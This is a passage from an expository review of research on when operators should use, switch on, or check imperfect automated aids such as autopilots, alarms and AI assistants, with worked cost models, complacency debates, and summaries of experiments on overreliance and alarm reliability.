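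Longer typing sessions also leave the pilot free for a smaller share of the time, which favours leaving the autopilot on. They make switching back and forth more attractive too, because the autopilot flies for longer after each setup. If typing sessions last 20 seconds instead of 10 and still come 40 seconds apart, the earnings of a pilot who always flies by hand fall from 1.12 to 0.93, below those of the autopilot.

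Urgency works differently because it makes switching less worthwhile, and the share of free time then determines which mode the pilot should stay in. With a two-second setup and typing sessions 40 seconds apart, a pilot with $M = 1.4$ earns 1.25 by switching the autopilot on and off if the typing can wait. If the typing is urgent ($P = 5$), switching earns only 1.06, so the pilot should leave the autopilot off and accept 1.12. In this case, a more demanding second task reduces use of the aid. If the urgent typing came every 10 seconds, the pilot should instead keep the autopilot on all the time.

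The workload of flying affects the decision through $M$. If a denser forest slows the pilot more than the autopilot, $M$ falls and the pilot should use the autopilot at lower levels of typing. At $M = 1.1$, the threshold rises to 91% free time, so the autopilot is the better choice even when typing sessions are 40 seconds apart. A worse autopilot has the opposite effect. If it earned half as much, $M$ would rise from 1.4 to 2.8, and flying by hand would be better than leaving the autopilot on if typing took up less than about two thirds of the pilot's time. In this model, even a very busy pilot should consider the aid's quality.

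### How well the model explains the crews

Kirlik concludes that the three pilots who kept to one mode may have been acting appropriately, given a badly designed system. He observed informally that the two who used both modes seemed to fly by hand when they had to navigate precisely, because the map cursor was too coarse to place a waypoint close enough to some cargo or to the home base. Manual control was much better than the autopilot there but may have been worse elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but it requires $M$ to change during a mission, whereas the model gives $M$ a single value.

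The model's fit to the crews' behavior is weak evidence that the pilots were weighing these costs. Kirlik had only five pilots, and he built the model after seeing that they had not done what the designers expected. Depending on $M$, the model allows a pilot to always use the autopilot or never use it, and Kirlik reports no separate measurement of each pilot's $M$. At his fixed values, the two policies earn the same when $M$ is 1.25. A pilot with $M = 1.8$ who always used the autopilot would have earned 1.00 when 1.44 was possible, and the mistake would not be visible in the record of modes. Pilots who disliked the autopilot, or never learned to use it well, could have produced the same record.

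Kirlik (1993), in *Supervisory Control in a Dynamic and Uncertain Environment*, found that an expert working alone did about as well on this task as novice crews of two, and that novices working alone did worse. The novices' behaviour gave some evidence that their adaptation to the task was limited in several ways. *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* presents the model as a way to predict what a "well-adapted operator" will do, and novices may not be such operators.

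The penalty $P$ is another weak point, because Kirlik could not measure it. He treats it as little more than a ranking of how urgent the typing was. His description of the task also leaves the right value unclear. Most typing sessions dealt with low-priority orders and a minority with emergencies, yet he bases his conclusion about the pilots on the results for highly urgent typing. The model also applies the same penalty to every session, whereas a real pilot could have used the autopilot for routine orders and left it off in an emergency.

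At typical values, however, the conclusion hardly depends on $P$. Even with no penalty for delay, a pilot with an eight-second setup and 10-second typing sessions could gain at most 1.7% by switching back and forth instead of keeping to the better single mode, so the pilots lost very little by ignoring the designers' plan. With a five-second setup and 15-second typing sessions, switching could have gained them up to 15%. The case for ignoring the plan is therefore strong for average typing sessions and weaker for long, routine ones.

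Kirlik anticipated the objection that designers need to know what operators will do, whereas his model is *normative* and calculates what they should do. He replied that skilled operators gradually adapt to their tasks, so the best policy is a useful first step towards predicting their behaviour. Researchers also need to know that policy, he argued, before they can identify where people fall short of it. He added that an aid is hard to justify if it doesn't help even a well-adapted operator. The last point is the most convincing because it holds whether or not the five pilots chose their modes for good reasons.

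The other objection is that quantities such as $P$ are too subjective to put into numbers. Kirlik replies that this counts against the model only if another method can handle the same complexity and still make explicit predictions. Without one, designers have to rely on intuition or on expensive, realistic simulations. With the model, they can at least calculate how fast setup has to be for a range of penalties, as in the table of setup limits. At $P = 2$ the limit is never more than three seconds, so a designer would have known in advance that an autopilot that took eight seconds to set up was too slow for urgent typing.

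A stronger test would first measure each pilot's manual skill and then give the same pilots a faster autopilot. With a one-second setup and no penalty for delay, anyone with an $M$ above 1.05 should start switching back and forth. Kirlik did not run this experiment, but later studies of optional aids have varied workload directly.

The model also makes the autopilot look better than a real one would be. *The Organization of Perception and Action in Complex Control Skills* (Miller and Jagacinski, 1989) reports that crews in the laboratory task did not have to detect or repair failed components. The model likewise assumes that a pilot can type without looking up at the autopilot. If the pilot had to monitor it, each typing session would take longer.

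### Setup costs in a flight simulator

Kirlik supports his explanation by citing Berg and Sheridan's *The Impact of Physical and Mental Tasks on Pilot Mental Workload*. He reports that pilots in their flight simulator were reluctant to use the autopilot because it was not worth the time and effort. The pilots' comments were more divided than his account suggests.

Seven pilots flew four versions of a simulated flight. In the hardest, air traffic instructions to change heading, altitude and airspeed came every two minutes at first and every 30 seconds in the last ten minutes. The pilots also had to remember to do other tasks at set times. They could use the autopilot, but had to engage its controls for vertical and sideways movement separately, which added a step. Berg and Sheridan note that the pace of this flight usually limited the pilots' use of the autopilot.

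Pilots disagreed about whether the autopilot helped under a heavy workload. Several said that when they were very busy, only the autopilot kept their workload manageable. Several others said that planning how to use it was worse than the demanding work of flying by hand. Berg and Sheridan conclude that pilots will avoid an aid if it is difficult or slow to set up.

The longer report of the experiment, *Effect of Time Span and Task Load on Pilot Mental Workload* (1985), suggests why they differed. The pilots who disliked the autopilot had thousands of hours of flying experience but had rarely used one. In the helicopter model, they had a high $M$ and probably a long $t$, the combination that most favours flying by hand. Setup time therefore depends on the operator's practice as well as the aid's design. All seven had at least four hours of extra training on the simulator, but this apparently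 didn't remove the difference.

Busy pilots may also be the least able to prepare an aid in advance. Several of Berg and Sheridan's pilots said that planning came second to immediate tasks, and they made more errors in their planning tasks when they had more manual flying to do. Setting up an autopilot is a kind of planning, so a pilot who would benefit from it during a busy period may miss the chance to engage it beforehand and then have no time to do so.

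This evidence about the choice to switch on an aid is only suggestive, because it comes from a few pilots' comments after their flights and not from a count of how often each pilot engaged the autopilot. In the other three versions of the flight, the experimenters either encouraged the pilots to use the autopilot or had them fly without it, so those flights are weak evidence of what pilots would choose.

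### Letting the computer do the switching

A designer can also spare the operator the setup by having the aid switch itself on. Chu and Rouse studied this arrangement well before the helicopter experiment, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*. In their simulation, the pilot had to fly an aircraft and use a checklist to respond to events in six other systems, such as the engines and the fuel supply. A computer could deal with the same events.

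Chu and Rouse modelled the pilot and the computer as two servers sharing a queue of events. The computer switches on when the queue grows to an upper threshold and off when the queue shrinks to a lower one. The gap between the thresholds keeps the computer from switching on and off with every event. Chu and Rouse set the computer to switch off only when no events were left, and used simulations to find the upper threshold that would keep the pilot busy about 70% of the time.

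| Pilot's other work | Upper threshold, events infrequent | Upper threshold, events twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot flies the aircraft | 7 waiting events | 3 |
| Pilot flies by hand | 3 | 1 |

The computer should step in sooner when the pilot is busier. When the pilot is flying by hand and events are frequent, the computer should start work as soon as one event is waiting. In an experiment with eight trained students, events waited less time when the computer helped. The wait fell further when the computer lowered its threshold from three waiting events to one whenever the autopilot failed and the student had to fly by hand. The computer made no errors, so the results apply only to a very reliable aid.

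When the aid engages itself, a busy pilot spends no time turning it on but has to keep track of which jobs it has taken. Chu and Rouse were concerned that the pilot and the computer might start on the same job, which would cause confusion and add to the workload. They had a symbol flash over the relevant instrument for four seconds before the computer acted, so that the pilot could take the job instead. A pilot who was in the middle of another checklist could not see the symbol and had to look for a message in the corner of the screen.

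## The cost of checking an aid

Leaving a running aid alone takes no effort, but checking whether it is right takes attention away from other tasks. For example, a pilot who looks up from the keyboard to see where the autopilot is heading types more slowly. The check is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss than it causes elsewhere.

### When a check is worth its time

Suppose an aid gives answers on many similar cases, and its user can check each answer before acting on it. Five quantities matter:

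- $r$ is the aid's reliability.
- $d$ is the chance that a check finds an error when there is one.
- $L$ is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- $t$ is the number of seconds a check takes.
- $\lambda$ is the price of attention per second.

If she follows the aid without checking, her expected loss is $(1-r)L$ per case. If she checks, an error gets through only when the check misses it, so the expected loss falls to $(1-r)(1-d)L$, but the check itself costs $\lambda t$. She should therefore check when

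$$(1-r)\,d\,L \;>\; \lambda\,t.$$

This assumes that a check never leads her to reject a correct answer. If correcting an error also takes effort, $L$ should be the loss she avoids minus that effort.

Suppose a check takes 5 seconds and finds 80% of errors, and each uncaught error carries a penalty of 100. Checking an aid that is right 70% of the time reduces the average penalty by $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 24$ per case. For an aid that is right 90% of the time, the reduction is 8.

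| Price of attention | Cost of a check | 70% aid (a check saves 24) | 90% aid (a check saves 8) | Reliability above which checking does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Check | Check | 94% |
| 3 | 15 | Check | Don't check | 81% |
| 8 | 40 | Don't check | Don't check | 50% |

It is best to check one aid and not the other only when the price of attention is between 1.6 and 4.8. Someone with little to do should check both, and someone with far too much to do should check neither. Either person may seem to ignore reliability while making the best choice. At a moderate workload, ignoring reliability is a mistake. When the price is 3, for example, checking both aids wastes 7 per case on the more reliable one, and checking neither loses 9 per case on the less reliable one.

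A rational person's checking should therefore become more sensitive to reliability as load rises from low to moderate, and less sensitive as it rises further. The range also depends on how reliable the aids are. For aids that are right 95% and 99% of the time, it runs from 0.16 to 0.8, so a person can be too busy to check either aid but should still check one that is right 90% of the time. An experimenter who finds that busy people check good and bad aids equally rarely cannot call this irrational without some estimate of $\lambda$.

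An aid's reliability still affects the results even when it no longer affects whether a person checks the aid. At a price of 8, following the 70% aid without checking costs 30 per case, compared with 10 for the 90% aid. A busy person who can choose between aids should therefore still prefer the more reliable one.

### Where the price of attention comes from

The loss from time spent checking an aid depends on which work the check displaces. Suppose an operator has one minute and three kinds of work. Each urgent job takes 20 seconds and prevents a loss of 8 per second. One other job takes 30 seconds and prevents a loss of 3 per second. She also has plenty of routine work, which prevents a loss of 1 per second.

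With one urgent job, she can finish it and the 30-second job and have 10 seconds left for routine work. A 5-second check displaces some routine work, so the price is 1. A second urgent job leaves only 20 seconds for the 30-second job and none for routine work, and the price rises to 3. A third urgent job fills the whole minute and raises the price to 8.

More routine work would not change any of these drawbacks of checking. Task load can therefore grow without giving anyone a reason to check less, so an experiment that adds a trivial second task may show no effect on checking.

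Load in the aided task affects the decision by changing how long a check takes, how many errors it finds and how reliable the aid is. Suppose harder cases make a check take 10 seconds and find only 60% of errors. Checking the 70% reliable aid is then worthwhile only while the value of attention to other tasks is below 1.8, compared with 4.8 before. If the harder cases also reduce the aid's reliability to 60%, the limit rises only to 2.4. It can therefore make sense to check an aid less on harder cases, even though it makes more errors on them.

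### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

When an operator overlooks an aid's failure, investigators often call the operator complacent. They also use the label outside automation. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, notes that rail investigators in Britain found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined. It also quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection, made in 2000, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

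Their argument rests on a comparison with an optimal observer:

1. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so each look at the aid takes attention from something else.
2. The best rate of looking depends on how often the aid fails and how much a missed failure costs. It is low for a very reliable aid and zero for one that never fails.
3. An operator who looks at the best rate will still miss some failures, because they happen between looks.
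4. To be complacent is to look less often than the best rate.
5. A missed failure is therefore no proof of complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to measure how often the operator looked and compare that with the best rate.

The earlier example supports the third premise. An aid that is 90% accurate makes about 10 errors in 100 cases. If the price of a check is 1, an operator who follows the rule checks every case and still misses 2 of the errors. If the price is 3, she is right to check nothing, and she misses all 10. Inferring complacency from the misses alone would also be circular, because complacency is supposed to explain them.

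For an aid that runs continuously, the best rate of looking also follows from a short calculation. Suppose failures are rare and occur at random, on average $q$ times per second, and each costs $K$ per second until the operator notices it. If she looks every $T$ seconds, she notices a failure after $T/2$ seconds on average. Her total loss per second is then $qKT/2 + \lambda t/T$, which is smallest when

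$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda t}{qK}}.$$

With one failure every 1,000 seconds, a loss of 10 per second and a loss of 5 per look, the operator should look about every 32 seconds. She should look half as often if the loss per look quadruples, and twice as often if the aid fails four times as often.

John Senders, who studied how people watch instruments, proposed a different standard, under which someone who has to follow a signal should look at it at least twice in each cycle of its fastest fluctuation. If a needle swings up and down once every 10 seconds, the observer should look at it at least every 5 seconds, however busy they are.

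Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) put Moray and Inagaki's proposal into practice in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They used a cost function to score the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and calculated the best strategy. Unlike the square-root formula, their model gave the same best strategy whatever the aid's reliability. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people whose aid was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the others. But these people's monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence that complacency did not cause the poor monitoring. A different cost function could change that conclusion.

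One objection to the optimal observer is that real operators do not know $r$ or $L$. An aid that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, so a short run of successes does little to distinguish it from a much better aid. An operator who stops checking also stops learning how good the aid is, so checks have a value that the rule leaves out. In 2015, track workers near Doncaster made a similar inference from a single success. They had walked back from their work once without incident while trains were running, assumed that they could do it again after lunch, and had a near miss.

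A defender of Moray and Inagaki can reasonably reply that the standard should be the best rate of checking given what the operator could have known. The dispute then becomes whether the operator's beliefs were justified, which researchers cannot determine from a record of eye movements.

Failures also cluster, which can't be seen from an aid's average reliability. Suppose an aid is right 97.5% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and one case in five is foggy. Its overall reliability is 90%, and applying the rule to that average at a price of 3 favours never checking. In fog, however, a check saves 32 and costs 15, so an operator who never checks loses 17 per foggy case. A researcher who used the average would not notice that she was complacent in fog.

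It is also hard to measure $\lambda$ or $L$ outside a laboratory, so a sympathetic analyst can excuse almost any neglect by choosing suitable values. The penalty for delayed typing in Kirlik's helicopter model had the same problem. These objections make complacency hard to prove and equally hard to rule out, but they don't justify inferring that an operator was complacent from a missed failure.

### Supervising several machines

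While an operator attends to one of several machines, the others may be getting worse. Neglect models describe this decline. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can be expected to perform acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore or maintain its performance. Together, these times give an estimate of *fan-out*, the largest number of machines that one person can control effectively. If each vehicle runs acceptably by itself for 45 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can control four. If she also needs five seconds each time to decide which vehicle to attend to, she can control only three.

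Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that these averages leave out too much, and replace them with probabilities that a vehicle will move from one state to another, such as from following a known path to waiting for a new destination. They use one set of probabilities for when the operator is attending to the vehicle and another for when she is not. They add the time she takes to choose the next vehicle and the kinds of vehicle she tends to choose, and combine all four in a simulation.

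The models are based on an experiment in which 64 people directed simulated vehicles through a building to collect objects. Each person did this for eight minutes at a time, with two, four, six and eight vehicles. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside when the building blew up. To pick up an object, a participant had to find an American city on a map. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others had an aid that suggested two cities and was right 70% to 75% of the time, vehicles that could choose their own destinations, or both.

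People collected more objects as the number of vehicles rose to six, but eight brought no detectable further gain. They also lost more vehicles with four than with two, and more with six than with four. Only the group with both kinds of help collected significantly more objects than the group with none, and help did not significantly change the number of vehicles lost. The simulation closely reproduced the number of objects the unaided group collected, but slightly overestimated how many vehicles that group lost when it had six or eight. As Crandall and colleagues point out, this shows only that the model can describe the data they built it from.

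The checking rule treats every case separately. Neglect models add the effect of time, so checking a vehicle becomes more useful the longer the operator has left it alone. With each added vehicle, attending to one also takes more attention away from the rest, even though the others are no harder to control.

The models are less informative about whether people check. When a vehicle chose its own destination, it waited 15 seconds so that the operator could overrule it. If she did nothing, the choice stood, whether or not she had looked at it. Crandall and colleagues also could not separate the time people spent choosing a vehicle from the time they spent watching the vehicles' progress, because that would have required knowing their intentions.

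### How deeply to check

Most checks can be quick or thorough. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides both whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into verifying the result. The worker alone succeeds with probability $p_w$ and the AI with probability $p_a$. Verification effort $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and reveals an AI error with probability $\phi(s)$. More effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. With $x$ for the probability that she delegates, her average cost is

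$$(1-x)\,C_w + x\,\big[\,C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\,\big].$$

$C_w$ is the cost of doing the task by hand, $C_a$ is the cost of running the AI, and $C_v(s)$ is the cost of verifying its output. The last term is the cost of redoing the task, which she incurs only when the AI is wrong and she notices.

If success is worth $b$ to her and failure costs her $\ell$, verifying a delegated task brings a net gain of

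$$(1-p_a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi(s) - C_v(s).$$

This is the checking rule with adjustable depth. The AI's error rate replaces $1-r$, $\phi(s)$ replaces $d$, $C_v(s)$ replaces $\lambda t$, and the expression in square brackets replaces $L$. That expression is what she can expect to recover by redoing the task, minus the effort of redoing it. She should keep verifying until the burden of a little more effort exceeds the gain, and should not start if this is already true of the first bit of effort.

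Huang and colleagues proved that the worker's best choice is always one of three: doing the task by hand, delegating it without verification, or delegating it and verifying. For any given depth of verification, her gain is proportional to how often she delegates, so if delegating is worthwhile, she should do it every time. A small difference in ability can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour.

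The employer's interests differ from the worker's. In the main example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears only 30% of the worker's costs. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The table applies these values to a worker who bears a cost of 2 when she does the task by hand. Her verification skill is $\alpha$, with $\phi(s) = 1 - 1/(1+2\alpha s)$, and effort $s$ costs her $s$.

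| Worker's best way of using the AI | Effort on verifying | AI errors found | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | – | – | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Poor verifier ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Middling verifier ($\alpha = 0.25$) | 0.44 | 18% | 70% | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Good verifier ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.72 | 59% | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

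All three workers gain from delegating, but the institution benefits only when the good verifier delegates. The institution in the example requires a value of at least 6.4, which the poor and middling verifiers would have met before they had the AI but do not meet afterwards. Both judge the AI's reliability and their own costs correctly. Whether they check too little depends on whose losses count, which Moray and Inagaki's optimal observer does not specify.

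Training the worker or improving the AI can also leave the institution worse off. A faster worker, for whom the effort of doing the task is only 1, works by hand when $\alpha = 0.3$, and the institution gets 7.2. If training raises $\alpha$ to 0.36, she starts to delegate and verify, and the institution gets about 7.0. An equally fast worker who is very poor at verifying does the task by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time, but hands it over unchecked when the AI improves to 70%, and the institution's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

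A heavier workload makes the difference in interests more serious. If the price of attention doubles for the workers in the table, so do the costs of manual work and verification. The middling verifier then stops verifying, and the good one finds 34% of the errors instead of 59%. Huang and colleagues model a shortage of time as a fixed budget, which can rule out manual work or thorough verification and leave the worker to delegate with less checking. In their model, paying workers for verification that the institution can observe makes verified delegation more common, though how much it helps depends on the worker's ability.

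Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how data could supply the model's parameters. One clinician, working alone, matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. The clinician matched them in 39.5% with the AI, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician's time per case fell from about 173 seconds to 117. In the model's terms, the clinician spent 107 of those 117 seconds on verification and found only 9% of the AI's errors. The 9% figure rests on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI, so it is weak evidence of how well clinicians check. Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test of the model.

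### Experiments that changed the cost of checking

The rule predicts that people will check more when errors cost more and when checks cost less. In 2008 Ezer, Fisk and Rogers tested both predictions with 16 adults aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74, who did a counting task with an imperfect aid. The experimenters varied the cost of an error and the cost of checking, and recorded how often participants agreed with the aid without counting for themselves.

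People relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as the rule predicts. Younger adults adjusted more than older ones, and participants tended to rely on the aid too little. However, the abstract also reports that reliance increased when verification cost less. The rule predicts the opposite, because people should count for themselves more often when verification costs less. Either this result is evidence against the rule or the abstract misstates the direction of the effect, so the experiment is good evidence only for the effect of the cost of errors.

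In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied the effort needed to check an AI's suggestions in several ways. Their 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions.

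Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so someone who followed a highlighted route could spot the error without solving the maze. The estimates in the table are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points, and a positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions.

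| Change | Size of maze | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| From a small maze to a medium one, no route shown | – | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| From no route to a highlighted route | Small | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
| From no route to a highlighted route | Medium | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| From no route to a highlighted route | Large | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| From a highlighted route to written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
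| From a highlighted route to written directions | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| From a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze to 50 cents | Large | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

A highlighted route clearly helped only in large mazes, where it saved the most work. Written directions were no better than no route. In a small exploratory study, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the illegal crossing coloured blue, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

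Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people would give up for an easier check. In each round, 76 participants chose between a maze paying 100 credits with no route shown and one paying less with a route. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

The effect of the bonus is the clearest sign that people choose how much to check, because the bonus raised the stakes without changing the maze, the AI or the route. The effect of maze size is harder to interpret, because someone who tried to solve a larger maze and failed would count as accepting a wrong suggestion, just like someone who never tried. The experiments support the idea that people weigh $t$ and $L$, but they don't test the effects of reliability or concurrent load, because they kept the AI's reliability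 at 80% and gave people one task at a time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret some earlier findings in the same way. Designs that force people to stop and think, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation, lead them to accept fewer of its wrong answers. These designs may work by making it harder to follow the AI without thinking, but they also lead people to accept fewer of its right answers.

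*Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, measured checking directly by recording time, clicks and pages visited. It varied the instructions, which may change what people believe about $r$ and $L$ but not the time a check requires. In one task, people warned about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the system's information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. On the more detailed part of that level, they averaged 74 seconds, compared with 48 in the control group. Individuals differed widely within each group, but the averages suggest that total time is a poor measure of checking, because a person can spend less time overall and still look more closely at the details.

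## How reliable an aid must be to help a busy operator

The user of an aid that is often wrong must either spend time checking it or accept some of its errors, so she may do better without it. The *break-even reliability* is the reliability at which she does equally well with and without the aid. It compares the same person's performance with and without an aid, which Sheridan and Parasuraman's formula does not, so it depends on how she uses the aid.

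Suppose she accepts the aid's answer without checking in a share $s$ of cases and decides the rest herself. If the aid is right with probability $r$ and she is right with probability $h$, her overall accuracy is

$$s\,r + (1-s)\,h = h + s\,(r-h).$$

The aid helps if its reliability, $r$, is greater than the operator's own accuracy, $h$. In Patton's experiment, accuracy fell from 74% with 2 ships on the screen to 49% with 28, so an aid that was right 60% of the time on both screens would have made people less accurate with 2 ships and more accurate with 28.

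A user who knew how good an aid was could ignore it if it was poor. So if people do worse with a poor aid than with none, they must be using it badly or it must be distracting them. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

### The estimate of 70%

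In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon analyzed 35 results from 20 published studies of aids that diagnose a situation, as alarms do. They used regression to relate an aid's reliability to the difference between people's performance with the aid and without it. The benefit fell to zero at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people diagnosed less accurately with the aid than without it.

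The break-even figure is imprecise. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, reports that reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results. If the aids were spread evenly between 55% and 100% reliable, a typical result would differ from the fitted line by the equivalent of a 16-point change in reliability. The average break-even point would then be uncertain by about 6 points either way if the 35 results were independent, but some came from the same study, so the uncertainty is larger. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same synthesis, put the threshold at around 75%. Both figures are rough averages over many tasks, and the break-even point for any one task could easily be 55% or 85%.

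Wickens and Dixon also found that people with a second task compensated for a poor aid in a way that protected their performance on the second task. Comparing performance on the aided task alone can therefore miss part of how an aid helps a busy person.

Schuler's own meta-analysis covers 22 studies in which people did an aided task alongside another task. Schuler separated *blind* responses, in which people followed the aid without checking, from those in which they looked at the underlying information. As alarms became more trustworthy, people followed them blindly more often and checked them less. The two trends crossed when about 70% of alarms were true, and the equivalent trends for silence crossed when silence was correct about 60% of the time. Schuler notes that this is close to the 2007 figure and suggests that people check appropriately, when an aid does more harm than good.

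This is weak support for a break-even point of 70%, because Schuler measured what people did rather than how well they performed. The percentages also refer to different things. The ice detector described earlier was right on 90% of flights, but only 32% of its alarms were true, so it would be far above 70% by one measure and far below it by the other. Only three articles provided data on checking after an alarm, and only two on checking when the aid was silent. Schuler also treated differences in workload as statistical noise, although the checking rule implies that the crossing point should fall as other tasks demand more attention.

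The meta-analysis is better evidence that people doing two tasks still respond to how good an aid is. For each 10-point rise in the proportion of alarms that were true, blind following of alarms rose by about 7 points. For each 10-point rise in the proportion of silences that were correct, blind reliance on silence rose by about 9 points. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

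An experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), which Schuler describes, seems to show that people are much more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, but people who respond to relative changes in the error rate could also produce this result. Blind following of alarms fell by about a quarter when the proportion of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. A drop from 98% to 93% in how often silence was right had the same effect. Both changes roughly tripled the chance of an error, from 10% to 30% for alarms and from 2% to 7% for silence.

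### How false alarms and misses take up attention

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, explain the costs of a poor alarm to a busy operator with a *reliance-compliance model*. They build on Meyer's distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, and predict that the two kinds of error do damage in different places:

- Misses make silence less trustworthy. The operator therefore keeps looking at the raw data, such as the gauges behind the alarm, and her other tasks suffer.
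- False alarms make alarms less trustworthy. The operator therefore responds late or not at all, and the aided task suffers.

Dixon and Wickens tested the model in two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew simulated drone missions while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. According to Schuler, the study compared no aid, a perfect alarm, and two alarms that were 67% reliable, one prone to misses and the other to false alarms. With the less reliable alarms, false alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were "relatively independent".

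In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used a similar simulation but recorded pilots' eye movements, whereas earlier work had inferred where pilots were looking from their performance. Thirty-nine student pilots volunteered, though the reported statistics imply that most analyses covered about 30. The pilots flew to a series of locations and answered a question about a target at each one. On the way, they searched the ground for small, camouflaged targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. They had 30 seconds to report each of the ten failures.

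One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that Wickens and colleagues describe as 60% reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. In the table, "busy" means the failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
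|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, not busy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, not busy | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Camouflaged targets found, not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Looking time on gauges, not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time on search window, not busy | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
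| Delay before first look at gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

When pilots were not busy, even the poor alarms more than halved their response times. When they were busy, pilots with a poor alarm detected far fewer failures than pilots with none. The same alarm can therefore be above the break-even point for a pilot with little to do and below it for a busy one. The simple formula predicts the opposite because a busy pilot's own accuracy is lower, but it leaves out the burden of checking each alarm, which is greater for a busy pilot.

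The pilots with many false alarms did worse than the alarm's errors alone can explain. The alarm sounded for nine of the ten failures, and three quarters of its alarms were true. If the pilots had responded to every alarm immediately, they would have caught about 90% of failures, roughly as many as the unaided pilots and probably sooner. Instead, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges and detected 42%. They may have judged that finishing the inspection mattered more. The break-even point in this case depended as much on how the pilots used the alarm as on the alarm itself.

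The pilots whose alarm had many misses behaved as the model predicts. After an alarm, they looked at the gauges as promptly as pilots whose alarm was perfect. While the alarm was silent, they spent more time on the gauges than pilots who had no alarm. They also found the fewest camouflaged targets, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. None of the alarms had much effect on flying or on the reports about the main targets, which suggests that pilots protected their most important task and let performance on the others decline.

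Some of the eye-tracking figures are rough. The shares of looking time for the four parts of the display add up to between 104% and 111%, so they are more useful for comparing groups than as exact proportions. Wickens and colleagues estimate that pilots with many false alarms spent about seven extra seconds examining the gauges after their first look, but the unaided pilots' average delay before looking is longer than their average response time, so the two measures cannot cover the same events.

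### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance on silence

If the two effects were fully separate, false alarms would not change what people do while an alarm is silent. But in the eye-tracking study, pilots who got many false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm. This evidence is not decisive, because the first group's alarm had also missed one failure, which gave them some reason to look.

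*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) removed this ambiguity by giving each poor alarm only one kind of error. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. After practice, they did 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge left its safe range in 40 of them. The false-alarm group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only 8 failures. Both alarms were right in 60% of trials.

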